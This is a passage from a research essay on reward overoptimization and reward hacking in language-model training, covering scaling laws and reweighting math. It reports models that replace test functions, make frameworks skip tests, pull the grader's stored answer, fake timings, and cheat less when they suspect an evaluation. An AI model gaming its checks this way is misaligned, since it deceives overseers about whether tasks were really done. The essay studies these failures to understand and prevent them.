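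The laws could also fail without an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant also class abrupt regime changes as extremal effects, and give the example of wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. The `run_tests()` loophole is a fault of this type.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. These methods have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, so one might expect the decline to disappear.

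In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the summary in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, this share rose and then fell. Runs with loose constraints peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

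The reinforcement learning law fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The experiment therefore supports a smooth, hump-shaped curve but doesn't show which formula describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one person preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers fits the data perfectly. So does a policy that gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability toward unfamiliar ones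 without fitting the data any worse.

They also tried to remove one known fault, a bias toward long answers, by penalizing length. The policy still overoptimized, possibly more than it did without the penalty.

### Do larger policies overoptimize more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, expecting the larger one to overoptimize substantially faster. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly identical. The result held with both a small and a large proxy. This counts against the adversarial prediction that stronger models exploit more, but it doesn't support the idea that they make fewer mistakes either. The researchers tried only two sizes and noted that they might have missed a trend.

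Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In the work on direct training, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized much less. The improvement can't be credited to the policy's capability alone, because in these methods one network serves as both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also brings a better proxy.

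*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the grader fixed. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, checked answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit. This share grew at a similar rate for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

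The clearest sign that policy size matters is in creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on the verdicts of language models that compared two stories, and rated the results with a larger gold judge. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. When a judge of the same size gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher.

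Larger policies may have found the reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. A larger policy might simply change more per step. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak of the four before it declined. On this evidence, policy size has no consistent effect on overoptimization, and the grader matters a great deal.

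### Choosing among random draws

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats from its starting point, they find that the gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The derivation treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about the rest, so a policy that relies on it can't expect to beat the best of $2M$ draws. The KL budget separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the lower of the two limits applies.

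They show that a policy can come close to the ceiling by picking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair once, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks all the answers. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so for large budgets this procedure falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about 1.4. If the comparisons are noisy, ranking answers by how many comparisons they win gives nearly the same result. In this picture, optimizing a reward model amounts to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws.

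More data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the ceiling by 41 percent. The useful KL budget also doubles, and exceeding it risks overoptimization, while using less misses some of the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation, or about 95 to 96 percent when label noise reversed a third of the preferences. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and marginally better when the labels were noisy,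 so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

This work supports the average-case framing because simple statistics of selection predict how much a policy can gain, without modeling an attacker. But the law predicts how high the true reward peaks and doesn't describe its later decline. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies have systematic errors as well as uncertainty from limited information. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't test how a policy behaves once training has changed what it writes.

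### From smooth curves to the average-case framing

The argument for the average-case framing is that true reward follows a simple curve over a wide range of optimization, and engineers can predict the later part of the curve from the earlier part. Better reward models flatten the decline by a predictable amount, and larger policies do not reliably make it steeper. If reward-model errors in general behave like this, an engineer can measure the losses early, stop near the peak, and treat the remaining loss as known. Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should allow more optimization before true reward peaks.

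The argument is weakest where it generalizes beyond the range tested. Suppose a reward model gives its highest possible score to an odd phrase that the starting policy produces once in ten million answers. Best-of-60,000 sampling would select an answer with the phrase on about 0.6 percent of prompts, too few to visibly change the average. At 7 million answers, or about 15 nats, half of the selected answers would contain it. A formula fitted up to 6 nats and confirmed at 10 would not have predicted this. The curves would look equally smooth whether the reward models had no sharp flaw within reach of optimization or had one just beyond the range tested.

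Some flaws are so rare that this hardly matters. Kwa and colleagues used a method developed for attacking language models to search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary answers from a Llama 2 chat model. The chat model's log-probability of producing that sequence was about −1,340, so sampling would in practice never produce it, and a policy that used it in one answer out of a hundred would be over 13 nats from its starting point. The flaws that matter for the dispute are too rare to show up in best-of-60,000 sampling but common enough for a long training run to encounter.

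The gold score also misses some flaws. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and their proxies from the same family of networks, and acknowledged that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human judges. An answer that both models overrate counts as a real improvement. Something like this may have happened in the creative-writing experiments, which also used one family throughout. In one of the runs with a verdict-only judge, 94 percent of the stories written at the gold score's peak began with the same line.

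## Test tampering and other sudden exploits

The smooth curves come from graders that are slightly wrong about many answers. When a grader instead has one specific fault, such as a test function that the model's code can replace, the true reward can stay high for a long time and then fall sharply.

### Sharp drops in small networks

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks on four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and trained networks of many sizes on each, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then measured the true reward.

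In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to brake, so the average speed went up. The average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations. This change in behavior came at a particular network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply.

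Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sharp. In the fifth, the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but raised the cost of treatment, with no sudden change in behavior.

These thresholds are network sizes, and each size is a separate training run, so the sharp drops don't show that behavior changes suddenly within a run. When Pan and colleagues instead varied the length of training on Riverraid, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then declined, much as it does with reward models.

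Measuring how well the proxy and the true reward agree early in training is not a reliable safety check. In the study, the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking later occurred, and negatively correlated only in the merging example. The researchers also built detectors that compared a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

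### Takeovers during language-model training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is the best-known record of test tampering in a commercial training run. The model was in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It was given partly finished software projects and had to get them to pass all their unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. In one attempt, the model added a few lines to the test framework's configuration file that made the framework skip every test.

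Two exploits spread to nearly all of the training environments. They appear as two large spikes on OpenAI's chart of cheating over time. Each spike fell sharply after staff noticed the exploit and fixed the bugs that allowed it. Skipping the tests works on any project, as does replacing `run_tests()`, which helps to explain how a single exploit could spread so widely.

Researchers have published a training environment with the `run_tests()` fault described earlier, so outsiders can now study how the exploit takes over from its first step. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt includes the name of the checking function but no indication that the model can define that function itself. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. A rollout counts as a hack if its code fails the real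 tests and passes only the version of `run_tests()` that the model wrote.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of rollouts. At that rate, about 18 attempts would occur in the first 80 steps. But in every run without an intervention, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions between steps 80 and 100.

After training, the researchers tested the models on other problems and renamed the checking function so a memorized name would not help. The models hacked 79 percent of the time. In another 14 percent of cases, they solved the problem correctly but replaced the checking function anyway. In total, they replaced it in 93 percent of cases, about a thousand times the share before training. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the behavior.

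Some answers solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. They are a sign of how far the habit spread, because the models had nothing to gain by cheating on those problems. In some runs, these answers became less common toward the end, and answers that only replaced the tests took their place. Once a model always replaces the tests, its reward no longer depends on whether its solution works, so training stops maintaining the skill it was meant to teach.

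The replacement functions were quite varied for such a small model. Some returned without checking anything. Others printed the results instead of comparing them with the right answers, or tested only the few cases whose answers the model had hard-coded. Some contained incorrect tests that the model's incorrect code passed.

### Planted flaws in other kinds of grader

Sharp exploits also occur in tasks without automated tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in which researchers built four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. Only one game involved code. The model submitted its solution in a data file that also had a score field, and it learned to change the score.

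In another game, the model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were right, with only occasional audits. It learned to say they were right even when they were wrong. A third game mixed harmful and harmless requests written in different styles, and the model learned to respond to the style instead of the content. In the last game, a grader scored the model's summaries by counting overlapping words, and the model produced summaries that scored well but were less coherent and useful.

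In the self-grading and writing-style games, models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more. Word overlap, however, rewarded the wrong thing from the first step, so models drifted toward it without having to discover an exploit. IBM Research's account is qualitative and doesn't show how often each game ended in cheating, but it suggests that the same kind of training can produce both patterns in this dispute.

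A more detailed experiment used an AI judge, which is closer to how developers grade essays and medical advice. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which one judge scores each answer against a list of criteria and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

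$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is the score from the ordinary judge, and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus is large, since the researchers counted any answer with $J$ above 0.5 as a success. Because they record $J$ separately, they can see when the policy stops improving and starts collecting bonuses.

Wang and colleagues tried four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise in the answer, and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the layout in the health tasks, and they suspect that in both cases the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus for it.

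Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 across the six runs. Onset is the first step at which both the gap between the full reward and $J$ and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature have passed their thresholds. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers used twelve pairs and took the step that came up most often. These six runs alone don't settle what determines the timing, which is the last part of the dispute over predictability.

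Whether this counts as sudden depends on the time scale. Wang and colleagues call the emergence "gradual rather than abrupt", so they report a range of possible onsets. But in four of the six runs, the onsets from all twelve pairs of thresholds fell within 14 steps of each other, and came after 68 to 478 steps, depending on the run. In five of the six, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent in the next 100 steps. That is a fairly steep rise after a long quiet period, but far from a jump between one step and the next. The slow run was the one that rewarded a special layout. Even when asked for this layout directly, Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent or more for the other features.

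The damage was smaller than in the LeetCode runs. On a test of health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, but those that learned to add certain words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. An answer can include a blessing and also give sound medical advice, and the reward counts both, so an exploit can appear in nearly every rollout while the model keeps most of its true reward. Replacing the test function, by contrast, earns the reward without doing the task.

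### How often finished models cheat

Developers rarely publish what happens inside their training runs, so much of the evidence about the largest models comes from testing them afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that several recent models had tried to cheat on its tasks. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3, which cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

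Some of the exploits were elaborate. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The grader had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that searched through the running grader, found that answer and returned it. The code also stopped the timer from waiting for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success.

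After o3 proposed the plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. Instructions made surprisingly little difference. Even when told to solve one of the tasks in the intended way, or not to cheat, o3 planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, although METR thought the model might have recognized that story as contrived.

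o3 received no reward for its score on any of these tasks. METR treats the cheating as a habit the model learned from training on similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested that explanation in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* by comparing four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Five of their eight settings did not involve code. In one, a model that hasn't reached its sales quota can log an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can withhold the link for rating its work from customers who seem angry.

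The trained model exploited its task more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others, which fits the large share of code in the training data. Part of the increase comes from greater competence, as some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. Each pair covers only two points in time, so the comparison can't show whether the exploits appeared suddenly, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave that question for later work.

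*Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The April 2026 model cheated less often than its predecessor on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, whether or not the models were told not to hack.

| Impossible task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
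| Coding | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The trend seems to have continued. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of environments that tempt a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of rollouts, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the environments, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated.

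It is hard to know how much of this is honesty. peralice added one line to a task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, by moving work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. peralice notes that these results come from a few days' work, but Anthropic's own figures are consistent with them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that the related model Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Claude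 Opus 5. A low cheating rate in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about how the model would act elsewhere.

Even an accurate rate would describe only a finished model, after the developer had fixed environments and trained against cheating. The LeetCode runs are better evidence of what training does when a loophole is left open.

### From sudden exploits to the adversarial framing

In the LeetCode runs, the average gap between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, $A$, was at most 0.0009. The trained models hacked 79 percent of the time, so their average gap was about 0.79, close to the maximum $W$ of 1. An engineer who expected harm in proportion to $A$ would have planned for almost none. One flaw was enough, and the model did not need to be large or especially clever. These results are the main empirical argument for the adversarial framing because they show that how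 rarely a model uses a flaw before training is a poor guide to how much harm the flaw will do.

Some apparent cheating may only be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which a prompt tells OpenAI's Astra model that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess, while giving it access to a powerful chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the program in none of five games. This is a good reason to distrust any single cheating rate, but unclear instructions don't explain the clearer cases. Replacing the tests doesn't make wrong code acceptable under any reading of a LeetCode problem, and o3 denied that its own plan was what the user intended.

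Researchers planted many of these loopholes or knowingly left them open, including those in IBM's games, CHERRL and the LeetCode environment. A planted loophole shows what training does with a flaw, but not how many flaws an ordinary environment contains. However, nobody planted the bugs in OpenAI's training run, and o3 found ways to cheat on METR's tasks even though METR had tried them on people and AI agents to make them resistant to cheating. Even in the 2022 study, where the proxies were flawed by design, some Riverraid networks found an unintended bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting and earn a high proxy reward.

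Selective publication is harder to answer. If training never finds a loophole, developers usually have nothing to write about and may never learn that the loophole existed. METR later released a collection of 10,919 transcripts, 103 of which contain unprompted reward hacking. Its staff had found such cases partly by looking for suspicious scores and for words like "cheating" and "exploit", and METR warns that the count doesn't show how common the behavior is. Studies that report every setting tested give a more balanced picture. Four of the nine proxies in the 2022 study did no harm as networks grew, and two of CHERRL's eight runs ended without hacking. Flawed graders therefore don't always lead to a takeover, even when researchers have chosen the flaws.

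Many of the exploits were easy to guess, and this limits the adversarial conclusion more than any other objection does. The LeetCode prompt includes the name of the function to replace, and the untrained model already tried the exploit about once every four steps. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which METR offers as one possible reason for the much higher rate there. In one of their multiple-choice settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues even told the model which wrong answer would earn the most points. There is no recorded case of a comparable takeover by a flaw that the starting policy would hit once in a billion attempts. In CHERRL, Qwen3-4B never exploited the two features it seldom produced on its own during the run, although their bonus was as large as the others'.

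## Why one selection rule gives both smooth and sudden failures

A single selection rule can produce both a slow decline and a sudden takeover, even though they seem to come from two mechanisms, one statistical and one adversarial. The rule multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward. Whether the failure is gradual or sudden then depends on which outputs the starting policy produces and how often.

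### Reweighting outputs by their reward

Take a developer who wants the highest possible average proxy reward but subtracts a penalty of $1/\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that trade-off is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures the *optimization pressure*, which is stronger when the penalty is weaker. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the average reward minus the penalty equals

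$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only optimal policy.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that the odds between two outputs are their starting odds multiplied by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 2$, if one output scores 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7.4.

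With zero pressure, the policy does not change, and the gap between proxy and true reward is its average-case value, $A$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) observes that with unlimited pressure, the policy maximizes reward over the outputs that the starting policy can produce. If those top-scoring outputs are also the most overrated, the gap reaches its worst case, $W$. The gap may stay well below $W$, because training raises $R$, whereas an attacker would raise $R - R^*$. If some honest answers also earn the top score, the policy still produces them under unlimited pressure.

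Real training approximates the formula through many small updates. According to *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), pressure accumulates when each round starts from the policy the previous round produced and nothing keeps the policy close to the original. A longer run then acts like a larger $\beta$.

The formula also gives the speed at which the average of any quantity $f$ changes for a given prompt:

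$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(f, R)$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with higher reward tend to have more of $f$. Biologists use a similar relation, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derived it for reinforcement learning and found that it closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training, including traits that the reward did not target. If $f$ is the true reward, its average rises while higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse.

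A smooth decline follows when the starting policy already produces a continuous range of outputs. Take the earlier example of answer length, with proxy reward $s$ and true reward $s - 0.1s^2$, but let $s$ be normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from its starting average. Reweighting moves the average of $s$ from 0 to $\beta$ without changing its spread. This costs $\beta^2/2$ nats and changes the average true reward by $\beta - 0.1\beta^2$. In terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the change is

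$$d\,(\sqrt{2} - 0.2\,d)$$

which is again the form of the best-of-n law. The true reward peaks at 12.5 nats and is back at its starting value at 50. Meanwhile the proxy reward rises by $\sqrt{2K}$ for a cost of $K$ nats, exactly the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed rewards. The curve has no jump because a little more pressure always favors answers that are only a little longer.

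### The price of a rare output

A pass/fail grader provides no such continuous path. An attempt that almost overwrites the tests earns no extra reward, so selection can favor only the complete exploit, however rare it is.

If a policy originally produced an output with probability $p$ and now always produces it, its KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, because the output has become $1/p$ times more likely. Ten nats are therefore enough to make an output certain if its original probability was $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. An output that started at one in a million requires 13.8 nats, and every further tenfold drop in the starting probability adds only 2.3.

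In this sense, training acts like an adversary with limited resources. It can reach flaws that ordinary use would almost never reveal, but reaching each one uses some of those resources, and no amount is enough to reach an output whose starting probability is zero.

The figure of 1 in 22,000 isn't a sharp boundary, because the policy need not use an exploit every time. Raising its share of outputs from $p$ to $\alpha$ costs

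$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

nats. For the same 10 nats, an output that started at about 1 in 1.9 billion could make up half of everything the policy produces. On the other hand, honest improvements use up the same budget.

Under the reweighting formula, an exploit that earns $\Delta$ more reward than an honest attempt becomes as common as honest attempts when $\beta\Delta$ is about $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the exploit's starting probability. Suppose every honest attempt at a problem fails, so $\Delta = 1$, and the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000. The exploit makes up 1.5 percent of attempts at $\beta = 5$, half at 9.2, and 98 percent at 13. A penalty above about 0.11 per nat would keep it in the minority. But the same penalty would also hold back a correct solution that started out equally rare, which is one reason a developer might not want it.

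### A takeover with two behaviors

In a simple example, a model has only two behaviors, an honest attempt and an exploit, and the exploit makes up a fraction $p$ of all rollouts. Each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the exploit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero when $p$ is one half.

| | Exploit starts at 0.0001 | Exploit starts at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds | −9.2 | −18.4 |
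| Reaches 10% of rollouts | step 70 | step 162 |
| Reaches 50% | step 92 | step 184 |
| Reaches 90% | step 114 | step 206 |

The second exploit starts out 10,000 times rarer, but its onset comes only twice as late. Both exploits take about 44 steps to climb from 10 to 90 percent of rollouts, and both end up in nearly every one. Starting probability therefore affects when the harm arrives but not how large it becomes. The model contradicts the average-case framing, which predicts harm in proportion to $p$. It also contradicts a simple adversarial view in which rarity makes no difference, since a run stopped at step 120 would show harm from the first exploit and no sign of the second.

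The model assumes that the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Natural policy gradient, an algorithm that corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, behaves this way when the rewards are fixed. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview of the theory, each update amounts to multiplying the probability of each option by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The size of the steps then depends on the difference in reward between the exploit and honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time and the exploit always does, the difference is 0.2 instead of 1, and the log-odds rise one-fifth as fast.

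Plain policy gradient makes the early phase far slower, and *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why. The policy computes each option's probability from a number called a logit, which grows at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage over the average reward, so a rare option barely grows, however good it is. Suppose the step size is set so that the log-odds still rise by 0.1 per step when the two behaviors are equally common. An exploit that starts at a probability of 0.0001 then takes about 25,000 steps to reach half of all rollouts, and one that starts at 0.00000001 takes about 250 million. The wait is now roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability, instead of to the logarithm of $1/p$. But the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes only about 66 steps, so the takeover looks even more abrupt after the long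 wait.

In one of Mei and Osband's examples, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them 1, 5 and 94 percent of the time. Plain policy gradient moves toward the second-best option and needs over 7,000 iterations to get away from it. Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to surprising successes, which shortens the delay considerably. But if the highest-reward option were an exploit and the second-best an honest solution, the delay would protect the designers, and a faster algorithm would remove that protection.

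In the LeetCode runs, a rare exploit took over within 100 steps. That looks more like the constant-rate model than like plain policy gradient, although step sizes in a toy model and a real run aren't directly comparable.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated a policy that can fail a task, solve it faithfully for an average reward of 0.8, or hack it for a reward of 1. When hacking starts out unlikely, the policy learns the faithful solution first. Once it performs well, only hacking can raise the reward further, and with enough additional training steps the policy shifts abruptly to hacking. The simulation reproduces a pattern from the coding experiments, where true reward rises for a long time and then collapses. Geodesic does not offer it as proof that language models behave the same way.

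### Finding the exploit before amplifying it

The calculations so far let training act on any probability above zero, but a real run must sample an exploit at least once before any update can reinforce it. If the probability stays at $p$, the chance that this happens within $N$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A run with 256 rollouts per step samples 25,600 rollouts in its first 100 steps. An exploit with a probability of 0.0001 per rollout has about a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in those steps. If the probability is 0.00000001, the chance falls to about 0.03 percent, so the table's takeover at step 184 would almost never occur. The run would need about 69 million rollouts, or 270,000 steps, for an even chance of sampling that exploit at least once.

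A human attacker who could read the grader's code would not need this luck. They would replace `run_tests()` on the first attempt, even if ordinary programmers rarely define a function with that name.

Chance can also affect whether a run ends in hacking. When Geodesic simulated small batches and large steps, some starting policies ended up faithful in one run and hacking in another, depending on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. Even some starting policies that led to the faithful solution under exact averages sometimes led to hacking when the simulation used samples.

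Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's starting probability of producing the rewarded output matters in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for reproducing a line from a film exactly. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.52 percent of the time before training. Its rate stayed flat for about 40 steps, then rose to 99.9 percent by the end. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48 percent and reached only 10 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model that did not produce the line in 10,000 samples before training never learned it.

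These are different models, so starting probability might not be the only cause. But when the researchers first taught Qwen3-1.7B to produce the line 14 percent of the time, the same training raised that to 98.7 percent. When they trained the line out of Qwen2-7B, the model no longer learned it. The threshold varies, since the LeetCode exploit took over from a starting probability of 0.09 percent.

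Partial credit lowers the barrier to learning. When Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many letters separated an answer from the target, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 percent. On a competition mathematics problem, another model improved from 3.9 to 10.2 percent when only the final answer counted, and to 92.2 percent when a judge also rewarded correct intermediate steps.

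The same should hold for exploits. Overwriting a function earns reward only when the override works, so the model has to find the complete exploit by chance. But if a grader rewards each test passed, a model might first hard-code one expected answer, then several, and finally all of them, earning reward at every stage. Training can then reach the finished exploit more easily than its starting probability suggests, because each intermediate step is fairly likely.

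### One loophole or many

A policy uses a single network for all its tasks, so an update on one task changes its behavior on others. Li, Pandey and Chen isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), using a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

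The reweighting formula predicts that training leaves the mix of accepted answers unchanged, because right and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward. An exploit should become more common only relative to behavior that scores lower. Before training, an average of 12.8 percent of each problem's accepted answers were wrong. But when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0 percent after training, and true accuracy ended at 84.0 percent instead of 97.4 percent.

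Li and colleagues attribute the difference to shared parameters. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability across the network, and each problem that rejects it lowers it. When they gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same answer no longer mattered. The increase for the universal answer is uncertain, because one of the ten runs accounted for much of it and the median run ended slightly below the starting share. With a larger step size, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

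This helps explain why an override of `run_tests()` can spread through an entire run, while a stored answer to one problem may disappear because it lowers reward on the other problems. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training likewise favors a general tendency to seek reward.

Many local exploits can also add up to a smooth curve, much as the jumps on single questions disappeared from Gao and colleagues' averages. If 100 loopholes each work on a different 1 percent of the tasks, and differ in starting probability and extra reward, their takeovers could be spread over 1,000 steps. Cheating on any one task would still rise steeply, but the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point every ten steps, which looks like steady drift. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that the flaws behind it are smooth.

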